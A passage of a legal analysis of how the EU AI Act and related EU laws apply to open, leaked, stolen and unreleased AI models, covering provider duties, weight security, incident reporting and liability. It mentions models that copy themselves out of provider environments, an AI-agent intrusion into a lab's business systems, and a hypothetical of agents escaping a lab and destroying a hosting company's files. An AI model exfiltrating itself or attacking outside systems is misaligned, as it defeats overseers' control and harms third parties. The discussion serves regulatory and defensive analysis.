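The rules on general-purpose models bind only providers. They don't require a company that runs a downloaded model to check whether the model's developer complied. The Commission explains this in its Service Desk FAQ, using the example of an employer that gives its staff a model already on the EU market. The company must still follow the rules for AI systems, which are the only duties in the Act that directly govern what people do with existing copies of a model.

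Suppose a firm in Warsaw builds an app on an open image model to create sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The Act has prohibited this since 2 December 2026, along with AI systems that generate child abuse material, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The firm breaks the Act no matter who made the model or when it downloaded the weights. From December 2027, a company that uses an open model to sort job applicants will also have to meet the high-risk requirements.

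These rules do much less about the dangers that define the systemic-risk class. Breaking into computers is a crime, but the Act does not list it as a banned practice or a high-risk use. *Article 2* (Mishcon de Reya copy) exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from all deployer duties. A criminal gang cannot rely on that exemption, but a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine is unlikely to deter it.

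### Models released before August 2025

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, paragraph 3, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For weights that have been public since 2024, much of the required work is paperwork. Providers can still write the missing documentation and publish a training summary, but it is too late to test the model before release. The European Commission does not require them to retrain an old model or make it unlearn data if this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they disclose and justify the omission.

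The delay can also cover new releases. Suppose a developer published a model in July 2025, improved it with much more training, and then published the new weights under a new name in November 2026. Under the same-model rule, both versions count as one model. The Commission accepts in its Service Desk FAQ that the 2027 deadline may still apply to a release "happening now", and that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

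The duties would apply to the improved version nine months late. They could still change how people use it if it is offered through an API, but if its weights are open, people would already have been downloading them for nine months.

Other developers get no such delay if they change an old model enough to become providers. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model from 2 August 2025 onwards, but only for its own modification. The third party could therefore have immediate duties for changes that the original developer could make to the same model without having to comply until 2027.

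### Developers with no presence in the EU

The best open-weight models now come from China. A Chinese developer that uploads weights to an American repository might argue that it never aimed them at Europe, since a free file has no delivery area or payment options that would indicate its intended market. The AI Office can answer that the developer offered the file to everyone. It can also point to any product sold in Europe that contains the model, unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU.

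A European company that ignores such an exclusion becomes the model's provider itself. It probably cannot claim the open-source exemptions, because a licence that excludes Europe does not let everyone use the model freely. A company should therefore check the licence for a territorial exclusion before building on downloaded weights.

Enforcing the Act is harder than establishing that it applies. A foreign provider of an ordinary open model needs no EU representative, so the AI Office may have nobody in Europe to contact. The provider of a systemic-risk model must appoint one, but if it refuses, the Commission can do little more than impose a fine, which it may be unable to collect. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about the provider's failings.

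The AI Office has more influence over a developer with European business to protect than over one whose only link to Europe is a download page. Siemens, for example, is working with Alibaba Cloud to build Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software, according to 虎嗅.

About 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, and 虎嗅 notes that no Chinese model developer is among them. Their absence is weak evidence of how they will treat the Act's duties for AI models, which the code does not cover. According to 虎嗅, these developers also have reason to be cautious about committing to the European market, because doing so may conflict with China's own restrictions on sending advanced model weights abroad.

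### Who uses open weights

Cost is one reason for European companies to adopt Chinese open models. 虎嗅 reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, and that another company, Lindy, cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. Both companies were pleased with the change, so their savings may not be typical.

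The other reason is that no government can cut off a model that a company runs on its own servers. In June 2026 US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline around the world, and President Macron warned at that month's G7 summit that the United States could cut off access overnight. European buyers therefore value open weights because access to them can't be cut off, which also makes a recall ineffective.

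Criminals can also benefit from published weights. If a provider notices someone using its API to plan an attack, it can close their account, but it can't cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded model.

### Whether only assessment before release can work

Lawmakers gave open models lighter duties because they expected them to support research, innovation and economic growth. Open weights also let independent researchers study a model without its developer's permission, and let a hospital use a model while keeping patient data on its own machines. For most models, these are good reasons to accept that nobody can undo a release, because a model that can only write marketing copy, for example, does not become a public danger when its developer loses control of it.

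But the Act can do little about a published model that could give many people a serious new ability to cause harm. Withdrawing the model does not remove existing copies, the one-third rule does not cover the people who remove safeguards, and the deployer rules barely cover hacking. As far as the Act's own tools go, those who argue that only assessment before release can work are therefore right, because the decision to publish such a model is the last one the AI Office can usefully influence.

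People can still expect too much from an assessment made before release. Testers use the methods and tools available at the time, but others will keep improving the published weights for years. A model that seems safe in 2026 may be much more capable in 2028, once someone has connected it to better software. The developer also has an interest in finding that its model is safe to publish.

Supporters of open release can object that blocking one model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. That is often true, but it makes the first release at each new level of ability more important, because later developers will cite it to justify their own releases. Supporters can also point out that society has defences outside the Act, such as ordinary computer security, but these work better if people have time to prepare.

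A developer can provide some of that time by offering a systemic-risk model through an API for several months before publishing the weights. The API launch places the model on the market, so the Article 55 duties apply while the developer can still change or withdraw the model. The developer can see how people try to misuse the model, and the AI Office can evaluate it without needing to prove that the Act covers an unreleased model. The Act does not require this sequence, but a provider that skips it will find it harder to show that it took the risks of publication seriously.

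## Who is responsible when weights leak or are stolen

The Act has no specific rule on who is responsible when a model's weights are leaked or stolen. Unlike publication, a leak or theft spreads the weights without the developer choosing to supply them. If the model was already on the EU market, its developer remains the provider. If the developer never released it, the model probably has no provider.

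### Three possible providers

Under Article 3(3), a provider must both develop a model and place it on the market. Theft splits these two acts between different people.

Suppose a thief copies an unreleased model from a laboratory in California and posts it on a file-sharing network, where Europeans download it. The laboratory developed the model but supplied it to nobody, since supply normally needs an offer or agreement. The AI Office could point out that Article 3(10) doesn't mention consent, whereas the EU trade mark rule, as the law firm CMS explains, covers goods put on the market "by the proprietor or with his consent". This contrast shows at most that a thief can place a model on the market, not that the laboratory placed it there.

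An accidental release is harder to defend. If an employee uploads the wrong file to the company's public repository, the company itself has made the model available. It can argue that a mistake is not an offer, but that argument weakens if the company notices the mistake and leaves the file up.

The leaker is not the model's provider, even if they sell copies, because they did not develop it. Nor is an employee who helped to train it, because the employer is the developer. A leaker who gives the files away may also not be acting commercially. The Act's duties for importers and distributors cover only AI systems, so they don't apply to someone who merely passes on or hosts weights.

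Someone who builds an AI system on stolen weights and sells it in Europe is the system's provider, but it is less clear whether they are also the model's provider. In the Guidelines, the European Commission treats a company as the model's provider if it builds the model into a European product even though the developer had clearly excluded the EU. This might cover stolen weights, because a laboratory that has refused the model to everyone has also excluded the EU, but the Commission assumes that the developer gave the company the model.

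Responsibility may also depend on whose name the model is sold under. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that a licensee who markets a modified model under its own name becomes responsible for it. A thief has no licence, but it would be odd to treat a thief more leniently than a paying customer. The objection is again that neither the thief nor the customer developed the model. In practice, this question matters most for an honest company that buys a stolen model sold under a false name and learns of the theft later.

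If the model was already on the EU market, a leak doesn't change the developer's status or existing duties, because it is not the first supply. Orrick reads the Guidelines as implying that the original provider also stays responsible for small modifications by others. That can't sensibly include documenting changes that a thief makes in secret. But the provider of a systemic-risk model should assume, as with published weights, that someone will remove the safeguards from a stolen copy.

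### When a product was "put into circulation"

The closest precedents concern the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products. Under that directive, a producer was not liable if it proved that it had not put the product into circulation.

In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice of the European Communities considered a failed kidney transplant in Denmark. Staff had flushed the donated kidney with a defective fluid, which blocked an artery and made the organ unusable. Another hospital under the same public authority had made the fluid. The authority argued that it had not put the fluid into circulation, because the fluid never left its control. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to be treated.

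In the same judgment, the Court said the exemption was mainly meant for cases where someone other than the producer had caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. Theft of an unreleased model fits that description closely. The Court also mentioned uses the producer did not intend, such as use before manufacture is complete, which would fit the theft of a half-trained model.

*O'Byrne*, a case about a child injured after a vaccination, produced a general definition of when a product is in circulation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-127/04* (2006), the product must have left the producer's production process and entered a marketing process in the form offered to the public. Stolen weights have left production, but the developer has not marketed them. If it sells access only through an API,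 it has never offered the public the weights in any form. A thief who sells copies might satisfy the words "a marketing process", since the Court did not specify whose process it must be, but *Veedfald* would still help the developer.

The analogy has limits, and they don't all favour the same side:

- Under the directive, the producer had to prove the exemption and the Court read it strictly. Under the AI Act, placing on the market is a condition for the duties, so the Commission should have to prove it. This helps the developer.
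- The Court interpreted "put into circulation" in light of the directive's purpose, which was to make producers liable without fault. It could interpret the AI Act in light of a different purpose, such as making sure that models used in Europe are safe.
- A stolen vial of vaccine is separate from the vials that the producer sold. A stolen copy of a model already on sale is still the same model, so the developer cannot treat it as a product that never reached the market.
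- Neither case involved a producer whose own carelessness let a thief in.

The rulings are also relevant to internal use. In *O'Byrne*, the Court held that handing a product to a closely connected but legally separate company might not put it into circulation if that company is really involved in making it. An American laboratory could cite this to argue that giving a model to engineers at its Irish subsidiary does not count as supplying it. Where a model screens customers' accounts, the AI Office could cite *Veedfald* in reply, because those customers, like the patient in that case, have come within the sphere of control of whoever uses the product.

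### Security duties before a leak

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of systemic-risk models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission describes preventing theft as one of the aims, though the article doesn't mention it. A theft does not by itself prove that the provider violated the requirement, since "adequate" security can still fail. The AI Office would have to look at what the provider did beforehand.

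Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand. At a minimum, these include an outside group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

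Signatories must also plan for insider threats, which the Code defines to include disgruntled staff, industrial spies, accidental leaks and models that copy themselves out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this last risk as a model enabling its own continued operation outside the provider's controlled environment.

A signatory to the Code must consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what its model can do, though the Code does not name foreign intelligence services. This may be the hardest standard to meet, because research indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and well-resourced attackers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

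Appendix 4 of the Code lists the protections for unreleased weights. They include encryption, background checks, a register of every device that stores a copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and limits on how fast data can leave. A signatory can use an alternative that achieves the same objective.

The limits on transfer speed work because weights are large. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in under seven minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need about 463 days at ten kilobytes per second.

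Commitment 6 of the Code exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters are publicly available for download. The Code doesn't require that the other model became available lawfully. If thieves published a frontier model, signatories could argue that every weaker model no longer needs protection under the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is narrower and requires the comparison to be with an open-weight model available on the market, which is the safer reading for a company to adopt.

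Second, the commitment ends when the parameters are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A thief could therefore end it by posting the weights, but not by keeping them private. Ending the commitment makes sense for the version that leaked, because there is little left to protect, but less sense for a newer version that the developer still holds.

### Reporting a theft

Article 55(1)(c) does not clearly require a provider to report stolen weights, because a serious incident must be an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, and a theft by people is hard to describe that way. The provider has lost something valuable, but that loss may not count as serious harm to property caused by its AI system. A model that copies itself off the provider's servers fits the definition better, although the harm must still be serious.

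The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach expressly covers the exfiltration of weights. The Code defines exfiltration to include access to weights or associated assets by an unauthorised person, as well as their transfer. A signatory therefore can't wait for proof that a complete copy was stolen, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the five-day period.

A signatory whose model weights are stolen should also revisit its Model Report. If it judged the risks acceptable because filters on its API block dangerous requests, that reasoning does not cover a copy without the filters. The Code requires the signatory to update the report when a serious incident has materially undermined the justification for accepting the risks.

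### Models that the Act does not yet cover

All these duties depend on the model's status before the leak:

| What leaked | Provider of the model | Did Article 55(1)(d) apply before the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| A systemic-risk model on sale in the EU | Developer | Yes |
| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run | Developer | Yes, on the Commission's same-model rule |
| A new systemic-risk model meant for release in the EU | Probably nobody yet | Disputed |
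| A model used or sold only outside the EU | Probably nobody | Probably not |
| A model without systemic risk on sale in the EU | Developer | No |

The third row is the most troubling, because a laboratory's newest model may be the one most worth stealing. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) to exclude planning, pre-training and post-training from the Act. On that reading, a laboratory could leave the weights of a finished but unreleased model on a poorly protected server without breaching Article 55. Those who think the risk duties begin with pre-training would disagree, at least if the laboratory intends to release the model in Europe.

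The leak itself is unlikely to change this. The AI Office might extend the Commission official's theory about escaped agents to stolen weights, but the same objection would apply, that the developer has supplied nothing. If the developer later releases the model in Europe, it becomes the provider then, and its risk assessment should account for the copies already circulating.

### LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

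If the LLaMA leak happened now, responsibility would depend on where the approved researchers were. If some were in the EU, Meta had probably placed the model on the market before the leak. Meta could argue that sharing a model for research is not a commercial activity, or that the scientific research exclusion applies. Both arguments are difficult for a large company that gives away a model with many uses. If all the researchers were outside the EU, the model would have reached the EU through the leak but would have no provider there.

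Even as the provider, Meta would have had few relevant duties. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. That is enough to count as a general-purpose model but only about an eighteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Meta would have had to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The open-source exemption would not have applied, because LLaMA's licence banned commercial use. The Act would not have required Meta to secure the weights to any particular level or to report the leak to the AI Office. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that providers of models without systemic risk have no comparable duties to monitor models after release or report serious incidents.

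### The leaked Mistral model, 2024

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but didn't demand that Hugging Face delete the file.

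Under the current rules, the model would have been placed on the market when Mistral supplied it to its first EU customer, not when it leaked. But Mistral might not have been the provider. Llama 2's largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. To become the provider under the Commission's one-third test, Mistral would have needed to train that model on roughly another 670 billion tokens. If Mistral had used fewer, Meta would probably have remained the provider, even though Mistral had changed the model and Mistral's customer had leaked it.

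The LLaMA and miqu leaks did not require a break-in, because people with authorised access already had copies. A developer that installs a systemic-risk model on customers' servers should therefore include those servers in its register of copies. Mensch said the leaked miqu file carried a watermark, which can help trace a leak but not prevent one.

Both models reached users before August 2025, so if either was on the EU market, its provider has the later deadline of August 2027.

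### The Anthropic intrusion, October 2026

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. An intrusion at Anthropic in 2026 did not reach weights either. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents got in through third-party software.

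The agents belonged to Cathedral, a security start-up in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), relaying a Washington Post story, reports that the agents reached meeting notes, salary details and staff chats about advanced models. Anthropic said they did not reach its AI systems' code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and accused the start-up of exaggerating the national-security implications. Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company who reviewed Cathedral's report, considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

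On these facts, Anthropic probably had no weight theft to report under the Code. Staff chats about a model are not its weights, and calling them "associated assets" taken from secure storage would be a stretch. Article 55(1)(d) covers the model and its infrastructure, not personnel records.

The intrusion is still relevant to the attacker that the Code's security measures are meant to stop, which the drafters described in 2025 in terms of ten professionals working for months. Cathedral's agents found a way into the business systems in less than 12 hours. That doesn't show that they could have reached the weights, which should have much stronger protection. But if agents can do more of an attacker's work, €1 million will pay for a more capable attack than it did when the drafters chose that figure, and a signatory should revise its Security Goal accordingly.

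## Which other EU laws apply where the Act does not

A company that damages someone else's servers, loses its model's weights or trains on private medical records may break the law in Europe even if the AI Act does not apply to it. Which law helps depends mostly on what triggers it. Several laws that people cite as backstops also apply only once a product is on the market, so they leave much the same gap as the Act. Others apply to acts that can happen before release, such as processing personal data, breaking into a computer or exporting software.

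| Law | Trigger | Who is bound | What it can demand | Which of the five activities it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | A product on the EU market, or first used commercially in the EU | Manufacturer, importer, EU representative | Compensation for individuals | Published weights; internal use in the EU; some military products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware or software on the EU market | Manufacturer | Secure design, reports of exploited flaws | Published weights that earn money |
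| Digital Services Act | An online service for users in the EU | Provider of the service | Risk assessment, action on illegal content | Internal models behind a public service; leaked weights on hosting sites |
| GDPR (data protection) | Processing personal data, with a link to the EU | Whoever decides on the processing | A legal basis, breach reports, deletion | Training, internal use, published and leaked weights, if they involve personal data |
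| NIS2 (network security) | Providing a listed service | Mostly medium-sized and large companies | Network security, incident reports | Leaked weights; escapes during training or internal use |
| Directive 2013/40 (cybercrime) | An intentional attack on a computer system | People and companies | Criminal penalties | Theft of weights; deliberate hacking with any model |
| Dual-use Regulation | Exporting a listed item, or any item for certain military uses | Exporter | A licence | Some military uses; some transfers of weights out of the EU |
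| Whistleblower Directive | A worker's report of a breach of EU law | Employers | No retaliation | Any of the five that another EU law covers |
| National tort law | Damage, usually through fault | Anyone | Compensation | All five, but only after damage |

### The Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. It replaces the 1985 directive interpreted in the *Veedfald* and *O'Byrne* judgments, and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, and its recitals give AI systems as an example.

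The directive defines placing on the market much as the AI Act does, but it defines putting into service more broadly, as a product's first commercial use in the Union, paid or free, if nobody has placed the product on the market before. This definition requires neither supply nor an intended purpose. A manufacturer can be someone who develops a product for their own use, and the directive has no separate rules for models and systems. A coding assistant that an American laboratory gives to its engineers in Dublin is therefore in service under this directive, without needing a recital to connect the model to the tool.

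The benefit is limited because only natural persons can claim, so a company whose servers an AI agent destroys cannot. People can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. They cannot recover for property used exclusively for professional purposes, or for data used professionally at all. A freelance designer could claim for a ruined laptop that she also uses at home, but not for the client files on it.

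A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A laboratory that tests an unreleased model only in California can normally prove this. The defence is therefore strongest for activities that the AI Act also does not cover.

For models within its scope, the directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can instead sue the importer or the manufacturer's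 authorised representative in the EU. The representative that the AI Act requires foreign model providers to appoint may count as an authorised representative under the directive, which would expose it to these claims.

The directive covers open weights supplied commercially, and its test for people who modify them differs from the AI Act's. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, the test depends on risk, not compute. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create or increase a hazard.

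Removing a model's refusals takes almost no compute but increases the hazard. It may still not count as a substantial modification, because the definition excludes changes foreseen in the developer's risk assessment, and a careful developer will have foreseen this one. The better the assessment, the easier it is for the person who removed the safeguards to avoid being treated as the manufacturer. The victim could then sue the original developer, who would reply that the defect did not exist when it published the weights.

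The directive has no military exclusion. A civilian injured by a defective army drone during an exercise in Poland could in principle claim against the company that sold the drone. National rules on military secrets might make the evidence hard to obtain.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software, but only for products supplied on the EU market. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Hannes Snellman's *About the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) (Proposal)* lists security updates for at least five years among these later duties.

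If a phone app can't work without the developer's model, the regulation treats the servers that run the model as part of the product, so they are in scope. A website chatbot with no such app is generally out of scope, as is the rest of the developer's network. A laboratory could therefore have to secure the servers behind its app but have no duty under this regulation for the research cluster where it keeps its unreleased models.

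Published weights are covered only if the publisher makes money from them or intends to. Under recital 18, open-source software that its manufacturer does not monetise is non-commercial. The AI Act is stricter, since free supply to win over developers can be commercial. But under recital 15, an intention to monetise also counts as commercial, for example through a platform that sells other services. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid API is therefore likely to be covered.

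Under the reporting rules, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product. If an escaped AI agent uses an unknown flaw in a commercial database, the first company with a duty to report may therefore be the database's maker, not the AI laboratory. The definition of an exploited flaw refers to a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether an agent that nobody told to attack counts as one. The database maker should report anyway, since it will rarely know on the first day who is behind an attack.

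### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier, for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of global revenue, twice the AI Act's maximum percentage for model providers.

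The Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce the systemic risks of the search function, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still count as a "related system" that the risk assessment must cover. The Next Web reports that experts say OpenAI's exact duties are hard to know without the full text of the decision.

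There are good reasons to doubt that the law can apply much more broadly. A researcher at Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, points out that lawmakers designed it for services that carry other people's content, whereas a chatbot also creates content of its own. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) concludes that the Commission may be able to act against X for building the chatbot Grok into its platform, but not necessarily against Grok itself.

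The Digital Services Act regulates online services, so it cannot cover the training or testing of a model that has no users outside the laboratory. But it can cover an unreleased model used to run a public service. If OpenAI used one to rank sources in ChatGPT's search results, the model would affect the risks that the company must assess under the Digital Services Act, even if the AI Act did not treat the model as on the market.

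It also provides a remedy for leaks that the AI Act lacks. A website that hosts files for users must let people report illegal content, and it risks liability if it knowingly leaves such content up. Stolen weights are probably a trade secret and sharing them is probably unlawful, so the developer could demand that a repository delete them. The remedy doesn't work for weights that the developer published under an open licence, or against file-sharing networks with no central host.

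### Data protection law

Of the laws in this section, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affects training most directly. It applies to the processing of personal data, which includes collecting web pages about people, filtering them and training a model on them. It binds the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, and has no general exemption for products still in development.

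A regulator has already used data protection law to stop training on particular data. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection authority took X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using them. The AI Act gives the AI Office no comparable power before a model is released.

The main legal question is what entitles a company to use the data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a developer can rely on its "legitimate interest" if it needs the data and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The Board also said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. That may be easier to show for a model that only employees can use than for one that anybody can download and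 probe.

If the training was unlawful, an authority can fine the company, order it to delete some of the data or, if proportionate, order it to delete the whole model. Deletion is a stronger remedy for an unreleased model than anything in the AI Act. It is weaker for published weights, because the developer can delete only its own copies.

The GDPR also has territorial limits. It covers companies established in the EU, and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. A Californian laboratory with an Irish sales company would struggle to deny that its training is linked to its European business. If it had none, an authority would have to argue that scraping web pages about Europeans amounts to monitoring them. Plans for a European launch therefore matter under the GDPR too, though less than under the AI Act.

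The GDPR covers the use of personal data regardless of how dangerous an AI system is, so a company can comply fully with it while training hacking agents on artificial data. Its rules on training may also loosen. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that governments agreed their position in October on the Data Omnibus, a package that includes proposals to ease the use of personal data for AI training.

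If stolen weights contain extractable personal data, the developer must normally also tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the theft, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

### Network security law

Of the other EU laws, NIS2, a 2022 directive, may be the most useful for leaked weights. It requires companies in listed sectors to secure their networks and report serious incidents. AI development is not a listed sector, but a large laboratory may qualify in other ways. Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act confirms that NIS2 applies to cloud services, including software that customers use online, if the provider is at least medium-sized. Online search engines are also listed, and the Commission has just classified ChatGPT as one. NIS2 also covers commercial research organisations, but only those established in the EU.

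Companies that qualify under NIS2 must secure the systems they use "for their operations or for the provision of their services". The word "operations" supports the view that this includes research servers, so a laboratory could have to protect an unreleased model because it also sells a cloud service in Europe. The laboratory could argue that NIS2 is meant to keep the listed service running and does not cover a separate research network, but that argument is weak if one password system controls access to both.

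NIS2's reporting rules also fit AI incidents better than the AI Act's do. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For cloud providers and search engines, a 2024 implementing regulation counts an incident as significant if it has led or could lead to the theft of the company's trade secrets. The theft of unreleased weights fits that description, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. An agent that takes control of an internal server might also qualify, because NIS2 covers incidents capable of causing considerable damage to others.

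National authorities, not the AI Office, enforce these rules. A foreign provider that offers cloud services in the EU must appoint a representative in one member state and answers to the authority there. That authority may know very little about AI agents, even if it has extensive knowledge of ransomware. NIS2 also doesn't require anyone to test what a model can do.

### Criminal law

Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish attacks on information systems, including access without permission and interference with data. The directive does not bind Denmark, which has its own offences. Prosecutors have jurisdiction if the attacked system is in their country, wherever the attacker is. Criminal law has the widest reach of the laws here because it applies even if the attacker has no product, customer or European office.

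The directive is hard to apply here because it covers only intentional acts, and an AI agent is not a person who can commit a crime. The staff who started the test intended the agent to attack targets inside the test environment. A company can be liable for an offence committed for its benefit, including when poor supervision by its managers made the offence possible, but a person must still have committed it.

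National law may narrow the gap. In Germany, for example, intent can include seeing a harmful result as a real possibility and accepting it. If engineers know their agents are attacking an outside company and let the test continue, a prosecutor has a plausible case. If they wrongly believe the test environment is secure, they are at most negligent, and the directive does not require states to punish negligence.

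Criminal law deals much better with people who steal weights from a server or use a downloaded open model for a break-in, but in practice police first have to identify and catch them.

### Export controls

Regulation 2021/821 controls the export of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It covers software and technology as well as machines, and sending a file electronically to someone outside the EU can count as an export. Exporters need a licence from a national authority for items on the EU's control list.

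The list, as updated in 2025, has no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models. It does cover some software by function, including software specially designed to create or control tools that break into computers. A company's hacking agent might meet that description, but the general-purpose model inside it probably wouldn't, because it wasn't specially designed for that purpose.

Unlisted items can also need a licence, for instance if the exporter knows that the buyer wants them for chemical weapons or, in a country under an arms embargo, for certain military purposes. A French developer that sent a model to such a buyer without a licence could break the law even though the AI Act exempts military systems. An American laboratory that keeps its weights in the United States exports nothing from the EU, and American export law governs it instead.

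Publication largely removes software and technology from these controls, because the list generally exempts both once they are in the public domain. If lawmakers added frontier model weights to the list, they would need to say whether first uploading them to a public repository requires a licence.

### Whistleblower protection

Enforcing several of these laws depends on facts that only insiders know. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive forbids employers to punish workers who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, including product safety, data protection and network security. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has extended that protection to workers who report breaches of the Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel, but workers can also go directly to the authorities.

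Workers may keep this protection even when it is unclear whether the AI Act applies. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach covered by the directive. An engineer in Dublin who reports that her company uses a systemic-risk model internally without assessing it should be protected, even if a court later holds that the model was never on the market. A "breach" also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it.

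A colleague in San Francisco would find it much harder to rely on the directive, because an American court would normally hear any claim about the employer's retaliation. The directive also does not affect governments' rules on classified information, so it gives limited help to someone working on a secret military model.

### An unreleased model damages servers in Munich

Suppose an American laboratory tests an unreleased model in Oregon. Agents running on the model escape the laboratory's systems, break into a hosting company in Munich, delete customers' files and take its service offline for three days. The company loses €2 million. Nobody has supplied or used the model in Europe, so the AI Act probably imposes no duties relating to it.

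#### The hosting company

The company's best claim is for negligence. No EU-wide law governs fault for AI damage, so such claims generally fall under national tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. Under EU rules, the law that applies is normally that of the country where the damage occurred, here Germany. National law largely determines jurisdiction over a defendant from outside the EU, and German law allows the company to sue where the harm occurred.

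The company would have to prove:

- **Damage to something that the law protects.** German law compensates negligent damage to property, but usually not purely financial loss. Deleting files can count as damage to the disks that stored them. The company would find it harder to recover income lost because of an interruption that damaged nothing.
- **Causation.** Its server logs must connect the attack to the laboratory's agents.
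- **Fault.** The laboratory must have taken less care than a reasonable developer would. An ignored alert or an earlier escape would be strong evidence. The company could also cite the Code of Practice as a guide to careful conduct, even though the Code does not bind the laboratory here.
- **The amount of the loss.**

Much of the evidence on fault would be in Oregon. German courts order far less disclosure than American ones, but a US federal statute lets a party to foreign proceedings ask an American court for documents. The company would be in a better position if the laboratory had published a detailed account, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

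The laboratory's best defence is that nobody could have foreseen the escape. Since the summer of 2026, that has been hard to argue for hacking tests in general, although a particular method of escape may still be unforeseeable.

If the servers were in Lyon, the company could also try a claim under French law, which makes people liable without fault for damage caused by things in their custody. It is uncertain whether software counts as a "thing" and whether a laboratory still has custody of an agent it has lost control of. If a court accepted both points, the company would not need to prove negligence.

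The company could enforce a German judgment throughout the EU against anything the laboratory owns there, such as money that European customers owe it. If the laboratory has no assets in Europe, the company would need an American court to recognise the judgment, or could sue in the United States from the start.

#### The customers

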